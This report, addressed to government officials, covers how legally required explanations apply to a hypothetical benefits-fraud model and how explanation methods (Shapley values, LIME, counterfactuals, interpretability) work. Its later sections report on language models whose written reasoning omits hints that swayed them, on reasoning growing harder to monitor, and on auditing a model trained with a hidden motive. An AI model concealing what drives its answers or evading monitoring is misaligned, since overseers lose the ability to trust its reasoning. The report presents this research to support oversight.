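Much of this list describes the model in general. FDA says that showing how the logic applied to a particular patient will help the clinician, but it does not require a full account of each recommendation for the exemption. A developer of a complex model could therefore argue that good documentation, validation results and a list of missing data are enough. The list covers knowledge limits better than credit law does, because a clinician who learns that the developer never tested the software on patients like hers can discount its advice.

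Software for critical, urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion in FDA's view, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, also gets worse under time pressure. FDA used to consider urgency under the third criterion and now considers it under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

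FDA also no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that fails the third criterion because it gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

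The Cures Act thus accepts an explanation in place of some assurance, since FDA does not have to examine the software as a device if clinicians can check its advice. This is reasonable when the advice comes from a published guideline that a doctor can look up, but less convincing when it comes from a statistical pattern in a million records, which no doctor can verify from one patient's chart. The statutory test also depends on what the software is *intended* to enable, and a busy clinician may never open the explanation. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their approach works. An agency that borrows this criterion for its own staff would be wise to require such testing.

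### Reasons for denied benefits

Claimants assessed by the fraud model have stronger rights than a clinician's patients because the Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as property and required timely notice of the reasons before a state cut them off. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits, the Court allowed the government to stop payments before a full hearing. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

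What due process requires depends partly on the risk of error, which an agency can measure by testing. An agency that knows its fraud model wrongly flags 1% of legitimate claims can more easily defend a brief procedure than one that has never measured the rate. If its tests show a rate of 10%, they are evidence that claimants need more protection.

The Administrative Procedure Act adds a duty to explain that doesn't depend on a property right. When a federal agency denies a written request made in connection with a proceeding, section 555(e) of title 5 requires prompt notice and, unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one, "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". Courts can also set aside arbitrary decisions, and they generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's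 reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

That case did not involve an algorithm, but it suggests a risk for agencies that use software to explain decisions after the fact. If the software produces a plausible reason that did not drive the decision, the agency may end up defending that reason.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, courts applied due process to an opaque formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid. When budgets fell, the state's notices did not give specific reasons. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the cuts until the state gave adequate notice. The next year the trial court held that the formula itself violated due process because it was unreliable, a problem that better notices would not have fixed. The state had discarded most of the records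 it collected to build the formula because it considered them incomplete or not credible.

In the other case, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district used scores based on students' test results in decisions about dismissing teachers. A private company calculated the scores and kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check them. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find errors in their scores. He did not think the company had to give up its trade secrets, but if the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the district would have to stop using the scores for dismissals. The parties settled before trial, which limits the ruling's value as precedent, but an agency buying a fraud model should treat it as a warning against contracts that keep the method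 from the agency.

As with the high-impact test, much depends on whether the agency keeps paying the claimant while it investigates. If it does, she has probably lost nothing that triggers a right to notice. If it stops her payments, she needs to know why, and the reasons for the score matter because nothing else justifies the pause. If an investigator later denies the claim because the employer has never heard of her, she needs to be told what the employer said, and the score hardly matters. The law is less settled for first-time applicants because the Supreme Court has not decided whether they have a property right in benefits they have yet to receive, although most lower courts that have considered the question have protected them.

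The Privacy Act may require further steps. When an agency checks benefit records against another database in a formal matching program, it generally can't suspend or deny payments based on a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it. A model that looks up employers in a state register could fall under this rule.

### What OMB requires of agencies

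OMB's rules on high-impact AI have weaker wording on explanations than any of these laws. In M-25-21, OMB requires agencies to ensure that people affected by AI-enabled decisions have timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". OMB does not say when an appeal would be inappropriate. Agencies can extend an existing appeals process to meet this requirement, which does not expressly oblige them to give reasons.

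OMB states its preference for explainable models in a separate instruction, which gives agencies 270 days to update their internal policies. Those policies "should aim to advance" the use of models that need less data and computing and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". An auditor would struggle to show that an agency had violated this, because the agency could buy an opaque model and still say it had aimed for a simpler one. The preference still helps an official who wants the one-page scorecard, properly tested, because she can use it to ask supporters of a more complex model to show that a simpler system wouldn't work.

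The memorandum also creates no rights for the public. A claimant who gets no explanation can't sue the agency for violating M-25-21, so she would have to rely on due process, the Administrative Procedure Act or the statute that governs her benefit.

OMB's previous memorandum, M-24-10 of 2024, had the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* and went further on notice. It required agencies to notify people when the use of AI resulted in an adverse decision or action about them, such as denying benefits or "deeming a transaction fraudulent". The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. An agency could delay the notice when giving it immediately would be inappropriate, for instance during an active law enforcement investigation.

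M-24-10 required agencies to meet any existing obligation to explain AI-driven decisions, but it did not create a new one. According to a footnote, a good explanation might cover how and why the decision was made, the data behind it, the design of the system and the wider decision process. OMB accepted that an exact account of a machine learning system might not be technically feasible, but it still wanted explanations to be "technologically valid, meaningful, useful, and as simply stated as possible", with more detail for riskier decisions. These criteria are close to the NIST principles on meaning and accuracy.

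Some commenters on the draft wanted stricter notice requirements, while others thought the proposed ones too burdensome. In its response, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB called a single notice rule for all decisions impractical and explained that the memorandum supplemented existing law. An agency official could waive a practice in the memorandum but not notice that due process required, and the same limit must apply to waivers under M-25-21.

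In March 2025, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) asked OMB to keep the 2024 transparency provisions, including notice to people harmed by AI decisions. A month later, M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 and dropped the individual notice requirement. This is probably the most important loss for claimants. A claimant who isn't told that AI was involved in a decision will find it hard to use her right to appeal, and she may spend the appeal arguing with the investigator about a fact that the model got wrong.

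Agencies can restore the duty themselves, because OMB encourages them to develop practices beyond the minimum. An agency could copy the 2024 notice terms into its internal policy and add the credit rule that reasons must be specific, principal and true.

### Applying the duties to the invented fraud model

Explanations can also help people evade fraud detection. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations, combined, can expose how a system works. Someone who filed ten false claims could compare the letters and learn what to change. The agency can reduce this risk by telling the claimant which facts in her file raised concern while withholding the exact weights and the threshold. It should not use the risk to justify a letter that omits those facts, since an honest claimant would then not know what to correct.

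The table sets out explanations for the hypothetical agency, assuming it pauses payments while it investigates. The claimant's notices are based mainly on the legal duties above, but telling her that a model was involved is a choice based on M-24-10. The other rows depend mostly on the agency's own requirement.

| Audience | Question | Content | Timing | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
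| Claimant whose payment stops | Why has my payment stopped, and how can I fix it? | The principal facts behind the flag, the source of each, what evidence would correct them, the use of a model, and how to reach a person or appeal | With notice of the pause, before she misses a payment | The letter cites only "irregularities" or a score, or gives a reason that did not drive the flag |
| Claimant whose claim is denied | What did you find against me? | The investigator's findings, the evidence, the rule applied and the deadline for appeal | With the decision | The letter gives the model's score as the ground for denial |
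| Investigator | What should I check first, and how far should I trust the score? | The main factors in this claim, any missing or doubtful data, and how often similar flags prove to be fraud | On opening the file | The investigator copies the listed factors into her findings without checking them, or gets no warning that the claim is unlike those used in testing |
| Appeal reviewer | Does the evidence support the decision? | The full file, the data as it stood when the model ran, and the claimant's reply | Before the review starts | The reviewer sees only the score and the investigator's summary |
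| Official who accepts the risk | How often is the model wrong, and are its stated reasons true? | Error rates by group, known limits, and tests of the explanations | Before launch and after every significant change | She signs after reading a few persuasive sample letters |
| Outside auditor | Can I reconstruct what happened? | Model versions, inputs, test records and copies of the letters sent | On request, from records kept since launch | Nobody can show why a letter gave the reasons it did |

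## Choosing a method of explanation

An agency that knows what its notices must contain still needs a way to find the true reasons for a score. Explanation methods are designed for different questions, so two of them can give different reasons for the same decision without either being wrong. If a requirement specifies only "an explanation", whoever builds the system decides which question to answer.

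| Method | Question it answers | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | How does the system decide every case? | A problem that a simple model can handle well |
| Feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs | How much did each input add, compared with a reference case? | The ability to run the model many times on altered inputs |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different for the result to change? | The ability to run the model on altered inputs |
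| Written reasoning | What steps did a language model write down before answering? | The full text |
| Interpretability research | What is the network computing internally? | The model's weights and internal activity, and specialists |

### An invented claim with three signals

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency builds a version of its fraud model with only three signals: a recent change of address (A), a bank account shared with another claimant (B) and filing at night (C). The model flags claims that score 45 or more.

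| Signals present | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Not flagged |
| A | 20 | Not flagged |
| B | 10 | Not flagged |
| C | 15 | Not flagged |
| A and B | 50 | Flagged |
| A and C | 25 | Not flagged |
| B and C | 15 | Not flagged |
| A, B and C | 55 | Flagged |

A claim with all three signals scores 55, which is 45 points more than a claim with none. If the agency has adopted the rule from credit law, the claimant's notice must give the principal reasons. The obvious way to find them is to add each signal on its own to a claim with no signals. The address change adds 10 points, night filing adds 5 and the shared account adds nothing, so the notice would list the address change first and night filing second.

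That accounts for only 15 of the 45 points. The other 30 appear when A and B occur together, because a shared account raises the score only if the claimant has also just moved.

### Dividing the score among the signals

The Shapley value deals with joint effects like this one. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the signals are the players and the score is the payout. The agency adds the signals one at a time in every possible order, records how much each signal changes the score when added, and averages those changes for each signal.

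| Order of adding | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 25 | 15 | 5 |

The averages add up to 45, and the shared account is now the second reason instead of night filing. The general formula for the share of signal i is:

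φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of signals, and S is any group of signals that leaves out i. |S| is the number of signals in S, and f(S) is the score when only those signals are present. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the signals in S come before i. With three signals, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when S contains one. For the address change, the sum is (1/3 × 10) + (1/6 × 40) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/3 × 40) = 25.

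In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee applied this idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that only one way of assigning shares to inputs has three properties: the shares sum to the model's output, an absent input gets no share, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

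The theorem is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an improvised division, but it doesn't show that they are the explanation a claimant needs. The method splits the 30 joint points equally between A and B, and someone who read only "25 and 15" would not learn that the shared account adds no points without the move.

The shares also depend on the reference case. SHAP normally starts from the model's average prediction, while the calculation above starts from a claim with no signals. Suppose a flood had forced everyone in the claimant's county to move, and the agency compared her with her neighbors. The reference score would be 20, the address change would get no share, and the shared account would get 30. Both calculations are correct, so a requirement should fix the reference case in advance. Otherwise, an agency could pick one that gives an awkward reason no share.

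Real models also have too many inputs for the full calculation. Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so 300 inputs have about 10⁹⁰. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast for every model. A quicker version exists for models built from decision trees, but the general approximations usually assume that the inputs are independent.

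That assumption is doubtful for benefit claims. A new address often comes with a new ZIP code, yet the approximation would also score claims that pair the new address with a stranger's ZIP code, and the model's behavior on these impossible claims would affect the shares. But if the method takes the correlations into account, an input the model ignores can get a share because it is correlated with one the model uses, and the agency's letter might then cite a fact that played no part in the score.

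A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. The best-known method, LIME, alters the claim in many small ways, runs the model on each version and fits a linear formula to the scores, usually giving more weight to versions close to the original. The weighting greatly affects the explanation. If the agency weighted all eight invented claims equally, A would get 25 points, B 15 and C 5, but the formula would score a claim with only A and B at 42.5, below the threshold, while the model scores it at 50. If the agency used only the claimant's own claim and the three that each lack just one of her signals, the shares would be 40, 30 and 5, which total 75 when only 45 points are available.

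*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) notes that LIME does not in general guarantee that the score is fully divided among the features. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. An official who receives a LIME explanation should at least ask how the vendor chose the weights.

### What would have cleared the claim

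A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest one, that would have changed the result. For the hypothetical claim, removing the address change lowers the score from 55 to 15, and removing the shared account instead lowers it to 25. Either removal would clear the claim. Removing night filing lowers the score only to 50, so the claim stays flagged.

This is probably more useful to the claimant than a list of shares. If the agency has confused her account number with someone else's, she now knows that correcting the error would have kept her claim away from the investigators. The agency also doesn't have to choose a reference case or decide how to split the joint points.

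A counterfactual depends on the threshold, so it can make a trivial input look decisive. If the agency flagged claims at 52 instead of 45, removing night filing would also clear this claim, although night filing adds only 5 points in every combination. With several hundred inputs, there may be thousands of changes that would clear a claim, and some would be accurate but no help to the claimant, such as telling a woman who fled a violent home that her claim would not have been flagged if she had stayed. The agency therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. It could give priority to facts that it may have recorded wrongly and that the claimant can document.

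Counterfactuals also carry more risk of evasion than a list of facts, since "use separate bank accounts" would help a fraud ring more than an honest couple. The agency could give the full list of counterfactuals only to the investigator and the appeal reviewer.

For this claimant, naming A and B as the principal reasons is easy to defend because they have the two largest Shapley shares, and removing either would have cleared her. Only the one-at-a-time method ranks night filing second. Other claims will be less clear, so the agency should write its method into the requirement before it sees any results. Otherwise its staff could choose the most convenient reasons for each claim.

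### The case for models that people can read

The eight invented scores follow a rule short enough to print on the notice. Each score starts at 10, with 10 points added for a recent address change, 5 for filing at night, and a further 30 for a recent address change combined with a shared account. Anyone who reads the rule can see that the combination added most of the points, without averaging over orderings. Lundberg and Lee, who designed their method for complex models, agree that a simple model is its own best explanation.

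*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can interpret directly. Rudin objects to the usual practice of building a second model to explain the first. A second model that matched the first perfectly would make the first unnecessary. Otherwise, some of its explanations are wrong, and readers can't tell which. Even when the two models' predictions match closely, they can rely on different inputs.

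Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused the tool of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, and that this correlation could explain ProPublica's finding.

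This objection is strongest against surrogates such as LIME, which imitate the model. A counterfactual such as "without the shared account, this claim scores 25" reports the model's own output, and exact Shapley values also come from the model's own scores. Rudin would fairly call them summaries of predictions rather than explanations, but a claimant can still use an accurate summary to find which record to check.

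Rudin's practical objections apply to every complex model. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current offense, and she suspects that many judges don't know this, though they could see it at once in a readable model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, most forms will contain at least one mistake. At the same error rate, about 95% of claims entered into a fraud model with 300 inputs would contain a mistake.

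The usual argument for complex models is that they are more accurate, and Lundberg and Lee start from this premise for large modern datasets. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability, at least for structured data, which fits in a table with meaningful columns such as age, income or date of last payment. On such data, she writes, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than short lists of rules or logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs.

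Rudin cites evidence from her own field. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting them. In criminal justice, a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

The COMPAS result shows only that three rules can match one commercial product, not that they can match the best complex model. A 1% difference can also be large. For the invented agency, one more percentage point of error on legitimate claims sends 2,000 more people a year to fraud investigators. Organized fraud may also be harder for simple models to predict than rearrest, because it often shows up in links between claims and the people behind it change their methods. But analysts can turn some of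 those links into readable signals, such as "shared bank account".

Rudin's evidence justifies trying a simple model first, but it can't show that the simple model will do as well as a complex one on a particular agency's data. She accepts that some high-stakes uses might require a black box, though she had not yet encountered one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial she co-wrote, recommends using complex models for high-stakes decisions only if absolutely necessary.

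An official can require the vendor to build the best readable model it can alongside the complex one, test both on the same past claims, and report the errors of each. The agency has a serious reason to use the complex model if it wrongly flags 3,000 fewer people a year, but if the difference is 50 people, it will struggle to justify a system that its own investigators can't follow. Vendors are unlikely to volunteer the comparison because, as Rudin notes, a company that charges for each prediction may have nothing to sell once the client can read the rule.

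### Language models and their written reasoning

Rudin's remedy isn't available for language models. They work on free text instead of columns of data, and nobody has built a model short enough to read that can summarize a case file nearly as well. Their calculations run through neurons, small units that each output a number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous group's study of 23 open models, counted how many neurons a model must keep to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 for each token (a word or part of a word). For a hypothetical claim file of 5,000 tokens, that would be more than 1.4 billion neuron outputs.

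An agency can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from the file, such as the employer's name and the date of the move, along with the page where each appears. A readable scorecard would then calculate the score. An official can check an extracted date against the page without understanding the network that found it.

If the language model makes the recommendation itself, the easiest explanation to obtain is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. An investigator may spot an error there, such as a misread date. But the chain of thought is also the model's output, and it can omit or misstate what drove the answer.

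Written reasoning may be getting less reliable as an explanation of a model's answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the same update, OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A routine upgrade could therefore make written reasoning less useful to an agency that relies on it. The agency should keep the text as a record of what the model wrote, but should not treat it as proof of why the model reached its answer.

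### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers look for the reasons in the network itself. For several years, most of them considered single neurons a poor place to start because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. They were then studying an approximation of the network, much as LIME's users study an approximation of a fraud model.

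*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on which outputs researchers ignore as too weak and on what they count as one job.

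In November, Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of outputs from one large group of neurons in another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text makes this test fairly easy, since a passage that activates a Colorado neuron is simple to tell apart from a page about cooking. The researchers accept that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

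In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the apostle. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

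*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that researchers can trace a model's calculations through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Since three research groups have now reached similar results, it is reasonable to believe that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers thought in 2023.

Labeling most of a model's parts falls far short of explaining a decision. inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number, rising from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Most of this work also uses open models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs,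 but expects at least some of them to carry over.

Other tools look for concepts instead of neurons. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the J-lens, which finds the internal pattern that makes a model more likely to use a given word later. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is strong evidence that the concept helped produce the answer and didn't merely accompany it. The head of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team replicated some of the findings on an open model.

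The patterns the J-lens finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so it might identify "fraud" but not "moved because of a flood".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that describes a model's internal activity in whole sentences. One copy of the model turns the activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, auditors who used the method found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The sentences can be false, and sometimes mention details that are not in the original text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised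 Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

Two leading teams have made explaining models completely a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later, toward catching and investigating bad behavior in current models, although the team continues some basic research. Officials shouldn't write a requirement that assumes complete explanations will become available.

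### What an official could demand from a developer

Suppose the hypothetical agency wants a language model to read claim files and recommend which to investigate for fraud. It could reasonably require the developer to test whether concepts such as nationality or religion are active when the model reads a file, and whether editing them changes the recommendation. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, which changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. If editing a concept such as religion changed the recommendations, the agency would have strong evidence of a problem that might never appear in the model's written reasoning.

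If the edit changed nothing, the agency would have learned much less. The J-lens might have missed the relevant concept, and auditors using natural language autoencoders failed at least 85% of the time to find a motive that was definitely there. An agency can require a developer to report what it looked for, which tools it used and what it found, but it can't sensibly require a certificate that the model has no hidden motives.

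A minimum percentage of interpretable neurons would be a poor requirement too. A developer could raise the percentage by ignoring more weak outputs or by defining "one job" more broadly, without helping the official understand why the model flagged a claim. The developer should also run its method on an untrained network as a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

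Evidence from inside a model is more useful for checking some claims than others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An official could ask for this kind of check when a vendor promises that a model has "unlearned" something. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labeled examples, so requiring internal methods for that task could make the system less safe.

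All of this depends on access to the model. The agency or its auditor can run the tools directly on an open model. A company that sells a closed model through an online service normally gives its customers only the model's text output, so the agency has to negotiate for internal tests before it signs the contract.

No developer can yet use a language model's internals to produce a complete, verified list of the reasons for one claimant's result. If the hypothetical agency has to give the claimant such a list, it should base the decision on a readable score or on findings an investigator has checked, and use the language model only to help find the facts.

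## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

After the hypothetical benefits agency has chosen an explanation method and drafted letters that read well, it still has to test whether the letters give the actual reasons for the fraud model's scores, and whether investigators who see those reasons make better decisions. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. The agency can test accuracy on the model alone, but to test usefulness it has to observe investigators making decisions.

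### Deleting inputs and scrambling the model

A deletion test removes inputs one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how quickly the model's score falls. If the explanation is accurate, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with none of the inputs, adds them in the same order and records how quickly the score rises.

The invented three-signal claim from the previous section shows how these tests can mislead. The claim had a recent address change (A), a shared bank account (B) and night filing (C), and it scored 55. Shapley values ranked the signals A, B, C, while adding each signal on its own to an empty claim ranked them A, C, B.

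| Ranking under test | Score as signals are deleted | Score as signals are added |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Shapley) | 55, 15, 15, 10 | 10, 20, 50, 55 |
| A, C, B (one at a time) | 55, 15, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 25, 55 |

The deletion test slightly favors the second ranking, which puts night filing above the shared account. The shared account adds points only together with an address change, so deleting it after the address change has no effect on the score. The insertion test strongly favors the first ranking. If the agency reported only the deletion result, the numbers would support the worse letter.

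The result also depends on what replaces a deleted input. Suppose the software replaces the claimant's address change with the typical value for a flooded county. Everyone there has moved, so the score stays at 55, and the best ranking now starts with the shared account. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in image models. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the order of the methods changed with the replacement, such as black pixels, noise or blurred patches. They also proved that the best method can change with the replacement even for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs.

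None of the tested replacements solved this. Replacements that removed more information also produced less realistic images, so the score might have dropped only because the images were unlike the model's training data. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from highly unrealistic images. Benefit claims with mismatched addresses and ZIP codes would raise the same problem. An agency should choose realistic replacements before it sees any results and try more than one.

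A good score on either test shows that the listed inputs control the output, but *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the score gives no information about the model's internal computation. A claimant's letter only has to name the right facts, so a good score is probably enough for that purpose. An engineer trying to repair the model would also need to know how it computes the output.

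A randomization test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. The tester replaces what the model has learned with random numbers, generates the explanations again and measures how similar they are to the originals. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the test for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. If the invented agency randomized its fraud model and the letters still gave the same reasons, those reasons would describe what looks suspicious in a claim rather than how the model had assessed it.

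Failing this test is a bad sign, but passing it proves little, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong. The result also depends on the task and data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this by redesigning the test with images built so that only one object determined the correct label. Two common methods passed the redesigned test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

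### When methods disagree

Checking whether two explanation methods agree can't replace these tests, because the methods may disagree and users may have no sound way to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Of the 25, 21 had seen the methods disagree. In a separate exercise, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to choose.

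Krishna and colleagues proposed several measures of agreement between explanations. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one counts only those with the same rank in both. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across the dataset. But LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP, and the correlation between their rankings of the eight shared features was weak enough that it could be due to chance. A lender whose notices list at most four reasons could therefore give applicants quite different ones depending on which method it used.

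Even one method can give unstable numbers. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped one input, age, into bands. Depending on the setup, the share that SHAP gave to age changed substantially in 45–94% of cases, although the predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features barely changed. Grouping age mostly changed LIME's shares for age no more than rerunning LIME on the same data did, but only because those reruns already varied so much. These results support listing the reasons in a letter in order, without percentages.

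*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between two methods is informative only if both explain the same output, use the same reference case and alter the inputs in the same way. It advises checking these settings first. Agreement does not prove accuracy, because two methods that both test the model on impossible claims can make the same mistake. To check accuracy, the agency needs cases in which it already knows the true reason.

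### Whether a language model admits what influenced it

The usual test of a language model's written reasoning introduces a known influence on the model's answer. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

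Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. Models acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before, and most often (79.4%) when it came from someone who had supposedly broken into the answer key.

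By a cruder keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in their final answers about 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. An agency that receives only final answers from a vendor would miss most of these mentions.

These rates depend heavily on the hints researchers use and how they judge the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, adding a panel of AI judges for unclear cases raised it to 82.6%, and using a single stricter AI judge gave 69.7%. The strict judge counted a case only if the reasoning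 treated the hint as a reason for the answer, while the phrase search counted any mention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under the strict judge. A requirement for "90% faithfulness" therefore means little unless it also specifies the hints and the judging method.

The most relevant experiment for the fraud model is in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026), which tested 15 open models, including some of the largest. The experiment placed clues to a user's preferences, such as political leaning, either in the user's message or in material the model retrieved with a tool. Some clues stated the preference, while others were raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. For answers that followed the preference, the experiment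 measured how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

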